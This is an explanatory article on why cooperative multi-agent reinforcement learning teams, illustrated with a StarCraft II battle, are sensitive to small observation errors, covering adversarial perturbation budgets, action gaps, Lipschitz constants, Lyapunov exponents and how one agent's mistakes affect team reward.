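# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning policies are sensitive to small observation errors

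## Cooperative teams, their observations and the ways these can be disturbed

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is software that controls one robot, vehicle or game unit, and its policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into an action. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control in power grids among the applications.

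Most training methods assume that the agents' observations are accurate. Outside the simulator, sensors drift and fail, and an intruder may tamper with them. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) believed their paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to study such tampering in a cooperative team. When they altered the observations of one of the five agents, the team went from winning nearly every battle to losing all of them.

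### A team that must pick one target

Their test was a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, played on a map called 2s3z. The map comes from a benchmark that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues presented in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). Two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters, face an identical enemy force. A separate agent controls each of the five allied units, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy.

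When five units face five enemies, they can all attack the same one to kill it quickly and leave only four fighting, a tactic players call focus fire. If each unit attacks a different enemy, all five enemies are damaged but keep fighting. Focusing fire can also lead to overkill, where units waste attacks on an enemy that is already about to die. The agents therefore have to agree on a target, and change it at the right moment, without communicating.

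The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines it by nine components, each with a counterpart in the battle.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the 2s3z battle |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | The set of $n$ agents | Two Stalkers and three Zealots, so $n = 5$ |
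| $\mathbb{S}$ | The true states of the environment | Position, health and shield of all ten units, and the time until each ally can attack again |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | The actions of agent $i$ | Four moves, stop, an attack on any of five enemies, and an empty action for dead units: eleven in all |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | The game engine, including the scripted enemy |
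| $R$ | The shared reward | Damage dealt, plus 10 points per kill and 200 for victory, scaled to a maximum total of about 20 |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | The possible observations of agent $i$ | Lists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1 |
| $O$ | The probability of each observation, given the actions and the resulting state | The rule that shows each unit only what lies within its sight range of nine |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | The horizon, or number of steps | The time limit of the battle |
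| $\gamma$ | The discount on later rewards | 0.99 |

The observation lists the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in sight, and the benchmark divides every feature by its maximum. The view is incomplete by design: a unit cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is merely far away. Since a single glance leaves so much out, an agent does better to choose its action from its whole history $h_i$ of past actions and observations, which in practice means a recurrent neural network with a running memory. Its policy is then a function $\pi_i(h_i) = a_i$, and the five policies together form the joint policy. Training aims at the highest expected team return,

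$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$. The return is not the same thing as the win rate. Damage earns reward even in a defeat, so a team can collect a fair part of the 20 points and still lose every battle.

### Training together, acting alone

With eleven actions for each of five units, the team has $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint actions at every step and far more possible policies over histories. Most methods handle this through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use everything in the simulator, including all five histories and the true state. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

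One family of methods, value decomposition, learns a score for the team's joint action and splits it into a score $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) take the plain sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Suppose one Stalker scores an attack on the left Zealot at 4 and on the right Zealot at 3, while the other Stalker scores the same attacks at 5 and 2. The best sum is $4 + 5 = 9$, with both attacking left, and each Stalker can find its part of this joint choice by picking the attack it scores highest. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small neural network called the mixing network. Its weights cannot be negative, so the team's score never falls when one agent's score rises, and the agents' individual best choices together still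 make the best joint choice. The mixing network is used only during training. On 2s3z, Samvelyan and colleagues measured median win rates of 97% for VDN and 99% for QMIX.

The decomposition has a limit that affects focus fire. Suppose two Stalkers face one Zealot on the left and one on the right, and earn 10 points if they attack the same one and nothing if they split. The first Stalker should prefer whichever Zealot the second attacks, but a single ranking of its actions cannot favor left in one case and right in the other. Amato notes that QMIX should fail where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same step. A trained team gets around this by using cues that both agents can observe, such as which Zealot is weaker. Agreement on a target then depends on their separate observations of that cue being consistent.

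Actor-critic methods form the other main family. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and during training a central critic estimates how good the joint action was. The algorithm uses this estimate to update the actors and discards the critic before execution. Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG) handles continuous actions such as motor forces. Its critic takes in all agents' observations and actions, and each actor shifts its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO) uses policies that give a probability to each action and limits how far one update can move those probabilities. In both families, no central component remains at execution to detect errors in one agent's observations.

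### What counts as a small disturbance

An observation perturbation changes what an agent observes without changing the true state. The definition comes from work on single agents. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and may hit a wall because it moves from its true position. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to teams. Each agent has its own set of allowed false readings, so two agents can receive different false readings of the same true state at the same moment.

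For an observation made of numbers, the perturbation is a vector $\delta_i$ that adds to the true reading, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps its size:

$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i + \delta_i, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

The cap normally applies afresh at every step. (The letter $\epsilon$ has other jobs in this literature, among them the rate of random exploration and the limit on MAPPO's updates.) What the cap permits depends on the norm, that is, on how one measures the size of a vector:

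$$\lVert \delta \rVert_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change to any single feature, so a budget of 0.1 lets each of the 96 features move by up to 0.1. For an enemy's health, that is a tenth of the full bar. The perturbation can lower one enemy's health reading and raise another's, so it can reverse the order of any two enemies whose true values differ by less than 0.2. An agent that targets the weaker enemy would then pick the wrong one.

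If all 96 features move by the full 0.1, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{96} \approx 0.98$ and an $\ell_1$ size of 9.6, the largest that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.98 also allows a change of 0.98 in one feature alone, enough to make a nearly dead enemy look healthy. Guarding against every $\ell_2$ perturbation of that size is therefore much harder than guarding against 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. This difference matters for robustness proofs based on randomized smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of the input), which commonly hold in $\ell_2$. A guarantee up to 0.1 in $\ell_2$ covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to $0.1/\sqrt{96}$, or about 0.01.

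The perturbations in Lin and colleagues' attack had an average $\ell_1$ size of 8.3, which would shift each feature by less than 0.09 if spread evenly but could push four features from one end of their scale to the other if concentrated. The method altered features in pairs and raised the step size whenever a smaller one failed, so its perturbations were closer to the concentrated case, and calling them "small" understates their size. Some features, such as a unit's type, are categories, and a fractional change to one gives a reading that no real battle produces. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on the continuous features alone and saw no major difference.

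### Noise, attacks, messages and missing information

Two experiments with the same $\epsilon$ can measure very different things, depending largely on whether the perturbation is random or worst-case. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random draw between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for each compromised agent as its baseline, clipped to the valid range of readings. It compares this baseline with perturbations optimised, for instance, to push the agent's action as far as possible from its normal one. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of perturbation: Gaussian noise, a greedy attack that follows the network's gradients at each step, and an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to find the most harmful perturbations. The greedy attack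 can miss the worst case for the team, because the perturbation that changes an action most need not be the one that reduces the return most over the whole episode. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so its standard deviation does not limit the size of the perturbation as $\epsilon$ does.

The number of compromised agents varies just as widely. Lin and colleagues attack the same agent throughout the battle. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks an agent at random at each step, both for Gaussian noise and for a perturbation that lowers the score of that agent's action. Han and colleagues give every agent an adversary, and *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) attacks $M$ of $N$ agents without fixing $M$. When the perturbation limit applies to each agent separately, the joint perturbation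 can grow with the number of agents. For five agents with 480 features in total, a limit of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ per agent allows a joint perturbation of up to 2.19 in $\ell_2$. Li and colleagues compare perturbing all agents at 0.1 with perturbing a single agent at 0.2, and find that robustness in one setting does not always carry over to the other. Because both the perturbation size and the number of agents change, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

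In the basic StarCraft battle, the agents exchange no messages. In many other systems they do, and a disturbance can then enter through the communication channel even when every sensor works perfectly. A false message can directly reach several agents, whereas a false sensor reading directly reaches only one. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) deals with such attacks on communications. A compromised agent here is one that still runs the policy it learned but acts on bad input, not one that someone else controls. Interference with an agent's actions is a separate problem, and the distinction matters in practice because Li and colleagues found that policies robust to disturbed actions may fail under disturbed observations.

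These disturbances differ from the ordinary partial observability that a Dec-POMDP already contains. A unit with a sight range of nine has incomplete information, but it learned its policy under that limit because the observation function $O$ is a fixed part of the task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares the two models for a single agent. The partially observable model gives each observation a fixed probability in each state, whereas the adversarial model only specifies a set of false states from which the adversary may choose.

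Han and colleagues show that if the adversary follows one fixed rule, a team's problem becomes a Dec-POMDP again, and the team could in principle learn to cope with the noise as it learns to cope with a short sight range. A worst-case adversary has no fixed rule, because the most harmful perturbation changes whenever the agents' policies change. Zhang and colleagues use a toy environment with three states to show how much the two problems can differ. The best policy under accurate observations earns no reward once an adversary mislabels the states, while a random policy still earns some.

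### From a false reading to a lost battle

Take a Stalker whose reading of one Zealot's health is off by 0.1. Harm to the team has to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, the false reading must change the Stalker's action. This depends on how sharply the network's scores respond to changes in their input, which the Lipschitz constant measures, and on the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest action scores. If the Stalker still attacks the same Zealot, the battle continues as it would have without the error, although the false reading stays in the network's memory and may change a later action.

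In the second stage, the changed action must harm the team. A shot at the wrong Zealot matters a great deal if the other four units needed that shot to kill the right one, but little if the right one is about to die anyway. Lin and colleagues note that their own attack needs more than a high rate of wrong actions, because the errors must occur where they reduce long-term reward.

In the third stage, the error's effects spread to teammates and later time steps. The stray shot changes the true state, so a Zealot that should be dead is still fighting and a Stalker stands in the wrong place. The other four units may compensate by finishing off the Zealot. But if the situation never came up in training, they may make mistakes of their own, even though they observe it accurately.

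## How a small change in an observation changes an agent's action

Whether a wrong health reading changes the Stalker's action depends on how steeply its scores change with that reading and on its action gap. A team of five has five networks, each with its own steepness and action gap. Because both are properties of a single network, nearly all the measurements come from agents trained alone.

### Steep scores and narrow gaps

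The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert}{\lVert x - y \rVert} .$$

If changing one health reading by 0.1 changes a score by 0.3, the ratio for that pair of observations is 3, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 3. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish a global constant, which covers all pairs of states, from a local one, which covers only states within $\epsilon$ of the current one. The local constant is what matters for a particular decision, but computing it at every state is intractable. An upper bound on the global constant is easy to compute by multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices, so four layers of norm 3 give a bound of 81. This bound is loose because it assumes that each layer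 stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Wu and colleagues note that a large global constant does not show that a policy is fragile.

Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) compares neighbouring samples from the flights of a trained drone controller. For the critic, the network that scores the controller's actions, it estimates a constant of about 6.0 in normal conditions and 5.6 under adversarial ones. Both estimates would miss any sharper change in the critic's output between inputs that never occurred in those flights.

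For an observation $o$ at which $a_1$ has the highest score and $a_2$ the second-highest, the action gap is

$$g(o) = Q(o, a_1) - Q(o, a_2).$$

If a perturbation lowers the best score by $\Lambda$ and raises the second-best by $\Lambda$, the gap $g(o)$ between them shrinks by $2\Lambda$. A change of at most $\Lambda$ in each score can therefore alter the greedy (highest-scoring) action only where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this condition to analyse errors in learned values. If every score has Lipschitz constant $L$, no perturbation smaller than $g(o)/(2L)$ can change the action. With a gap of 1 and a constant of 6, this threshold is about 0.08.

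A larger perturbation may still not change the action, because scores tend to rise and fall together. If a false reading makes the whole battle look worse, all eleven scores may drop without changing their order. The agent changes its action when another action's score rises, relative to the top score, by more than the original gap between them.

### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose that, near the current observation, the gap between attacking the left Zealot and attacking the right one is linear in the 96 features, and that each weight is 0.05 in size:

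$$g(o + \delta) = 0.2 + \sum_{j=1}^{96} w_j \delta_j , \qquad |w_j| = 0.05 .$$

An adversary who can change each feature by 0.05 lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. All 96 changes then reduce the gap, by a total of $96 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.24$. The gap falls from 0.2 to −0.04, so the Stalker attacks the other Zealot. A change of 0.042 per feature would have been enough.

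Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the features by similar amounts but in unrelated directions, so most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{96} \times 0.05 \times 0.05$, or about 0.024. To flip the action, the sum would have to be more than eight standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-16}$. Someone could test this observation with this noise a billion times and never see the failure, yet an adversary limited to 0.05 per feature succeeds on every attempt.

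The two perturbations have the same typical length, about 0.49 in $\ell_2$, but differ in direction. In 96 dimensions, a random direction almost never aligns closely with the weights. The worst-case perturbation changes the gap by $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$ times the standard deviation of the change caused by random noise, and this ratio grows with the number of features. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports the same effect in a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which withstood uniform random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest harmful perturbation. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived bounds showing that nonlinear classifiers resist random noise as long as their decision boundaries do not curve too sharply.

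The ratio depends on how widely the weights are spread. If one feature carried the whole weight of 4.8, the worst case would still move the gap by 0.24, but one standard deviation of the noise would move it just as far. The action would then flip about one time in five, and random testing would soon find the problem. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that the chance of a random failure can shrink exponentially as the dimension grows, but it also gives a linear case where the chance stays above a fixed level however many dimensions there are.

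Real sensor faults often fall between Gaussian noise and the worst case. A miscalibrated sensor might add 0.05 to every reading. If 60 of the weights were positive and 36 negative, the gap would move by 0.06. That is more than twice the standard deviation under Gaussian noise and a quarter of the worst-case change.

Trained control policies show a similar contrast between random noise and deliberate attacks. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports on agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the single-agent method behind MAPPO, while random noise disturbed their actions. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the average return was 4,366 without disturbance, 4,393 under random noise and 899 under the strongest attack. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the corresponding returns were 3,108, 2,951 and 1,773. These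 experiments disturbed actions instead of observations, and the strongest attack chose its perturbations for their long-term effect, so direction alone does not account for the difference. Still, training with random noise and performing well under it gave the agents little protection against the strongest attack.

### Why the best actions are nearly tied

In reinforcement learning, an action's score estimates the whole return, so the scores for attacking the left Zealot and the right one both include all the reward expected over the rest of the battle. The two scores differ only by the effect of a single action, and the agent can often make up for a poor choice one step later.

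*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result from Wang and others, in which an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average score of 15 and an average action gap of 0.04. A 1% error in one action's score would be 0.15, almost four times the gap. Nagarajan and colleagues added a network layer that builds every action's score on a shared baseline. The gap grew relative to the average score in a large majority of the 57 Atari games they tested. Small gaps therefore result partly from how the network represents its scores, not only from the games.

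*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) had already obtained much larger gaps on an episode of Space Invaders by changing the learning rule. A larger gap helps against observation errors only if the scores do not also become steeper. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the gap and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, so the action flips at the same perturbation.

Another measurement suggests that in many states, an agent's top actions have nearly equal estimated values, so a small change can switch which one it picks. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the greedy actions of Atari agents before and after a single training update. The action changed in about 9% of states for one type of agent and 6% for another. On Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the greedy actions after the agent had stopped improving. A learning rule that widens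 the gaps between action values substantially reduced these changes.

Those changes came from the network's weights, with the observations held fixed. Weight changes and observation errors both affect an agent's action by changing its scores, so the same states are plausibly sensitive to both, but Schaul and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would need to measure how steeply the scores change with small changes in the observation. It would also need the distribution of action gaps over the states the agent visits, because an average gap does not show how many states are close to a tie.

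There is also a good argument that near-ties matter less than they seem to, because confusing two actions that really are almost equally good loses almost no reward. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that even errors averaging zero make greedy choices unstable when the gap between action values is small. However, *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that the harm comes mainly when the gap and the noise are of similar size and neither is small.

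This objection is strong for a single agent but weaker for a team. Attacking either of two Zealots may be equally good for a Stalker only as long as its teammates attack the same one. Its scores for the two targets can then be nearly tied even though switching targets alone would do a lot of harm.

### How greedy selection turns a small change into a jump

Agents trained with VDN or QMIX always take the highest-scoring action at execution. Their scores may change smoothly while their behaviour does not. A softmax policy, which gives each action a probability, shows where the jump comes from:

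$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(o,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(o,b)}} .$$

The sharpness $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours higher scores. In the linear example, with only the two attacks to choose from, the worst-case perturbation changes the probability of the original choice as follows.

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Gap of 0.2, before | Gap of −0.04, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
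| 4 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the step from scores to probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 at sharpness 1. At sharpness $\beta$ the constant is $\beta/2$. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart with two possible actions, the measured value at sharpness 4 was 1.9996, compared with 2 from the formula. The experiment used a randomly initialised agent, so it tests the formula but not the sensitivity of a trained policy. The constant grows without limit as the sharpness does, and a greedy policy has no finite Lipschitz constant, however smooth its scores are.

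This limits what general bounds can promise. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the constant in a bound that Zhang and colleagues had proposed for single agents in 2020. Their version is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2 \max |R|}{(1-\gamma)^2} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[ D_{TV}(\pi, \pi^{\text{wc}})[s] \big] .$$

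Here $J(\pi)$ is the normal expected return and $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ is the return under the worst adversary. The average runs over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. For a greedy policy, this distance is 0 where the action stays the same and 1 where it changes.

With a discount of 0.99, the factor in front is 20,000 times the largest reward, while the largest possible loss is 200 times that reward. The bound therefore exceeds the largest possible loss once the adversary can flip the action in more than 1% of the visited states. The actual loss may still be small, because many of those flips may be harmless. But limiting the change in a greedy policy's output guarantees little about its return unless flips are very rare.

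### Errors that grow in the control loop

A policy with continuous actions, such as the motor forces that MADDPG handles, has no threshold of this kind. A small observation error generally changes the force slightly, the force changes the robot's true position, and the next observation reflects that change. The error may die out or grow. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures which, by comparing two runs that start a tiny distance $\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert$ apart:

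$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \approx \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert \, e^{\lambda t} .$$

With a negative exponent the two runs converge. With a positive one they separate exponentially, until the limits of the system stop them.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for agents they trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3. The exponents were negative for SAC and TD3 in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but positive for all three algorithms in every walking and running task. The same simulated bodies had an exponent of zero when no controller acted on them, so the trained policies caused small differences to grow. In one test, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps, and the total reward varied widely.

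In a follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured Lyapunov exponents for SAC and PPO on walking robots and simulated humanoids. The reciprocal of each exponent is a number of steps called the Lyapunov time. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions are no longer meaningful.

| Task | SAC exponent | SAC Lyapunov time, in steps | PPO exponent | PPO reward, out of 1,000 |
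|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.043 | 23 | 0.008 | 959 |
| Walker Walk | 0.066 | 15 | 0.046 | 961 |
| Walker Run | 0.084 | 12 | 0.107 | 656 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.065 | 15 | 0.012 | 84 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.192 | 5 | 0.012 | 28 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.206 | 5 | 0.010 | 12 |

At the SAC rate on Humanoid Walk, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps. A low exponent is not a sign of good control. Some of the lowest exponents in the PPO column are for the humanoid tasks, where PPO had learned almost nothing.

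Young and Pugeault attribute this sensitivity to the reward. The Humanoid Walk reward depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, which leaves the limbs free to drift. When they trained the SAC policies further with a reward for staying close to one successful run in every observed dimension, the exponent on Humanoid Walk fell from 0.192 to 0.003. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the new reward also specified exactly which movement to reproduce. The effect was weaker for PPO, whose exponent on Walker Walk rose slightly, from 0.046 to 0.053.

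All these exponents describe how a displacement in the robot's true state grows. They show what can happen once a false reading has moved the robot, but not how far a given false reading moves it. The 2024 experiments also tested observation noise directly, on Dreamer V3 trained with and without a penalty on diverging trajectories. With the penalty, rewards under noise improved in four of six tasks and stayed similar in two.

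However, changes in the exponent did not closely match changes in performance under noise. On Walker Stand, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 without a clear gain under noise. On a task that involved swinging a pole upright, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, but performance under noise still improved. Measurements show that trained policies can amplify tiny differences, but it is not yet established that the exponent predicts how well a policy tolerates bad observations.

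### Memory

A recurrent network adds another feedback loop, inside the agent, because each hidden state depends on the previous one. If a single false reading shifts the hidden state and the network keeps 90% of that shift at each step, about a third of it remains after ten steps. If the network instead enlarges the shift by 5% at each step, the shift is 63% larger after ten steps.

Two studies applied Lyapunov exponents to recurrent controllers. One of them, *UF-RNN* (2025), tracked the hidden states of networks that control a robot opening a door. A network trained without noise had a low, steady exponent. In networks trained with noise, the exponent peaked at certain stages, and in one of these networks the peaks coincided with decisive moments such as grasping the doorknob. An error could therefore matter much more at some steps than at others.

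*Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (2025) measured a single exponent for a recurrent network and its physical environment together. The exponent did not fall during learning when the recurrent connections lacked a rule that reduces each neuron's sensitivity after better-than-expected outcomes. Both studies show that a memory's sensitivity depends on training. Neither tested how long one false reading affects a cooperative agent's later actions, so it remains a conjecture that memory prolongs the effects of such errors in a StarCraft team.

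### What accurate training data leave out

An agent learns from the situations that its own policy produces. As it improves, it meets fewer bad situations, so its scores for them depend on extrapolation. A false reading can match one of these rarely seen situations.

Schaul and colleagues recall earlier experiments in which an agent trained only on another agent's data often failed to learn well. Even a copy of a strong policy could become unstable and collapse when it continued training on a fixed set of the original's experience. They consider errors in this extrapolation a likely cause. It is reasonable to suspect the same weakness when a sensor reports an unfamiliar state, but the experiments did not involve false observations.

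An agent trained on accurate observations can also learn to rely on their accuracy. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, distinguish this problem from the lack of smoothness in neural networks. In their example, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one may be better in fog because a small steering error there would not cause a fall.

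A smoother network would reduce the steering error but would not move the agent to the other bridge. The bridges are a thought experiment, but StarCraft teams may face a similar choice. If a team assigns exactly enough shots to kill a Zealot, it wastes none when every reading is correct, but the Zealot survives if one Stalker shoots at something else.

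## What one agent's wrong actions do to the team

When a Stalker shoots at the wrong Zealot, the amount of reward the team loses depends on how the reward combines the five units' actions. The team can lose a fifth of its reward, all of it, or none from that one wrong action.

### Separate shares and joint tasks

If five robots each clean one room and one of them stops, the team still cleans four rooms. If the same five have to carry a table that takes all of them to lift, the table falls as soon as one lets go. Let $x_i$ be 1 when agent $i$ acts correctly and 0 when it does not. Cleaning has a separable reward, which is a sum of individual contributions. Carrying has a joint reward, which is a product:

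$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i , \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

One failure among $n$ agents lowers $R_{\text{sum}}$ by $1/n$ and $R_{\text{all}}$ to zero. A lighter table might need only three of the five robots, so two could let go without any loss.

Suppose each of five agents independently errs 5% of the time. The table below gives the expected reward as a share of the maximum. In the last column, one agent is always wrong and the other four still err 5% of the time.

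| Task | Five agents, each wrong 5% of the time | One of the five always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent earns its own share | 95% | 76% |
| All five must be right | 77% | 0% |
| Four must be right | 98% | 81% |
| A majority must be right | 99.9% | 98.6% |

Suppose each agent independently acts wrongly 5% of the time. A team of five fails 23% of the time if every agent must be right, but only about 0.1% of the time if a majority is enough. Coordination therefore amplifies errors when every role is indispensable and dampens them when roles are redundant. If one agent is always wrong, the majority team's success rate falls only slightly, but failure becomes about twelve times as likely because the team can tolerate only one further error instead of two.

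This protection depends on the errors being independent. If fog caused errors in all five agents at the same moments, 5% of the time, every task listed would succeed 95% of the time, and a majority would be no safer than a single agent. The formulas also assume that a failing agent contributes nothing, but a robot that pushes the table the wrong way does more damage than one that lets go.

In StarCraft, each unit's damage adds to the team's total, but killing an enemy takes enough shots on that enemy, and winning requires killing every enemy. One agent's wrong action can therefore reduce the team's return only slightly and still lose the battle. The agents also have to agree on a target to focus fire.

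### Teams with and without strength to spare

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured how much failed units hurt teams trained with QMIX. In its StarCraft tests, each unit had a fixed chance of "crashing", which meant that it acted at random for the whole battle. In one battle, three Stalkers and five Zealots faced an identical force. In another, designed to give the team some spare strength, eight Marines (light infantry with guns) faced five Zealots.

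| Chance that a unit crashes | Chance that none of the eight crashes | Wins, evenly matched battle | Wins, battle with strength to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 94% |
| 5% | 66% | 65% | 82% |
| 10% | 43% | 44% | 72% |

In the evenly matched battle, the win rate stayed close to the chance that no unit crashed, as expected if a single crash usually lost the battle. The Marines did much better, winning 72% of battles at a crash rate of 10%. All eight units kept working in only 43% of battles, so the Marines must have won at least half of the battles in which some unit crashed.

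This comparison is rough because win rates in the evenly matched battle varied by 8 to 11 points between training runs, and the two battles differ in their units as well as in their slack. The crashed units also chose random actions, which a unit with a false observation would not normally do. Even so, the same algorithm with the same number of agents produced one team that could hardly tolerate a single failure and another that often could.

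### Values learned with competent teammates

Training gives a second reason why one agent's errors can cost more than its own share. VDN and QMIX learn the team's score by moving it towards a target, which adds the reward just received to the best score available at the next step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') .$$

The maximum assumes that every agent will take its best action from the next step on. Lin and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates do not accurately predict the team's reward when some agents misbehave.

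Suppose a Zealot's charge is worth 12 points to the team when both Stalkers cover it and 6 when one of them has moved away. If both Stalkers covered the charge in nearly every training battle, the learned score for the charge stays near 12. The Zealot's own scores come from the same training, so it may charge even when one Stalker is too far away to cover it.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well estimates of the team's score identify harmful mistakes. At each step, their attack, RTCA, searches for the agent and wrong action that would reduce the score most, so it depends on a good estimate. They tried the estimates that VDN and QMIX learned in training. They also trained a new estimate with the Sarsa rule, which replaces the maximum in the target with the score of the actions the agents actually take next, including occasional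 random ones.

The difference was large for VDN. When an attack disturbed one agent at each step in a battle with three Stalkers and five Zealots, the team won 42% of the time if the attack used VDN's own estimates and 6% if it used the new estimates. In the 2s3z battle, the team won 87% and 52% of the time, respectively. VDN's estimates had evidently missed many of the most damaging mistakes.

QMIX's estimates did better than VDN's. On 2s3z, they produced an attack exactly as strong as the new estimates did, with the team winning 52% of battles either way. The new estimates produced a stronger attack with three Stalkers and five Zealots (32% wins against 48%) and a weaker one with eight Marines (84% against 74%). Each figure comes from only 32 battles, so a gap of ten points is about three battles. There is good evidence that VDN's estimates of the harm from a teammate's errors are wrong,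 but not much evidence that QMIX's are.

Zhao and colleagues tested how training with reliable partners affects behaviour. Two agents on a 10-by-10 grid had 20 steps to touch two buttons, losing a point at every step and gaining five for each button. After training with QMIX, each agent took the shortest path to the button nearer to it. When one agent froze, the other touched its own button and then wandered without going to the second.

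Each agent observed only its own position, so the working agent could not tell that its partner had stopped. It could still have walked on to the second button, as agents trained with frozen partners did. This would have done no harm with a working partner, because the episode ends once the agents have touched both buttons.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar gap when eight Stalkers fought three Stalkers and five Zealots. While all eight units worked, the team had enough spare strength to win by attacking without pause, so it never learned a tactic for harder battles. With some units out of action, it would probably have done better if a few Stalkers had drawn the slower Zealots away while the rest fought the enemy's Stalkers. Its win rate fell from 89% at a crash rate of 1% to 69% at 10%.

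### One Stalker out of five

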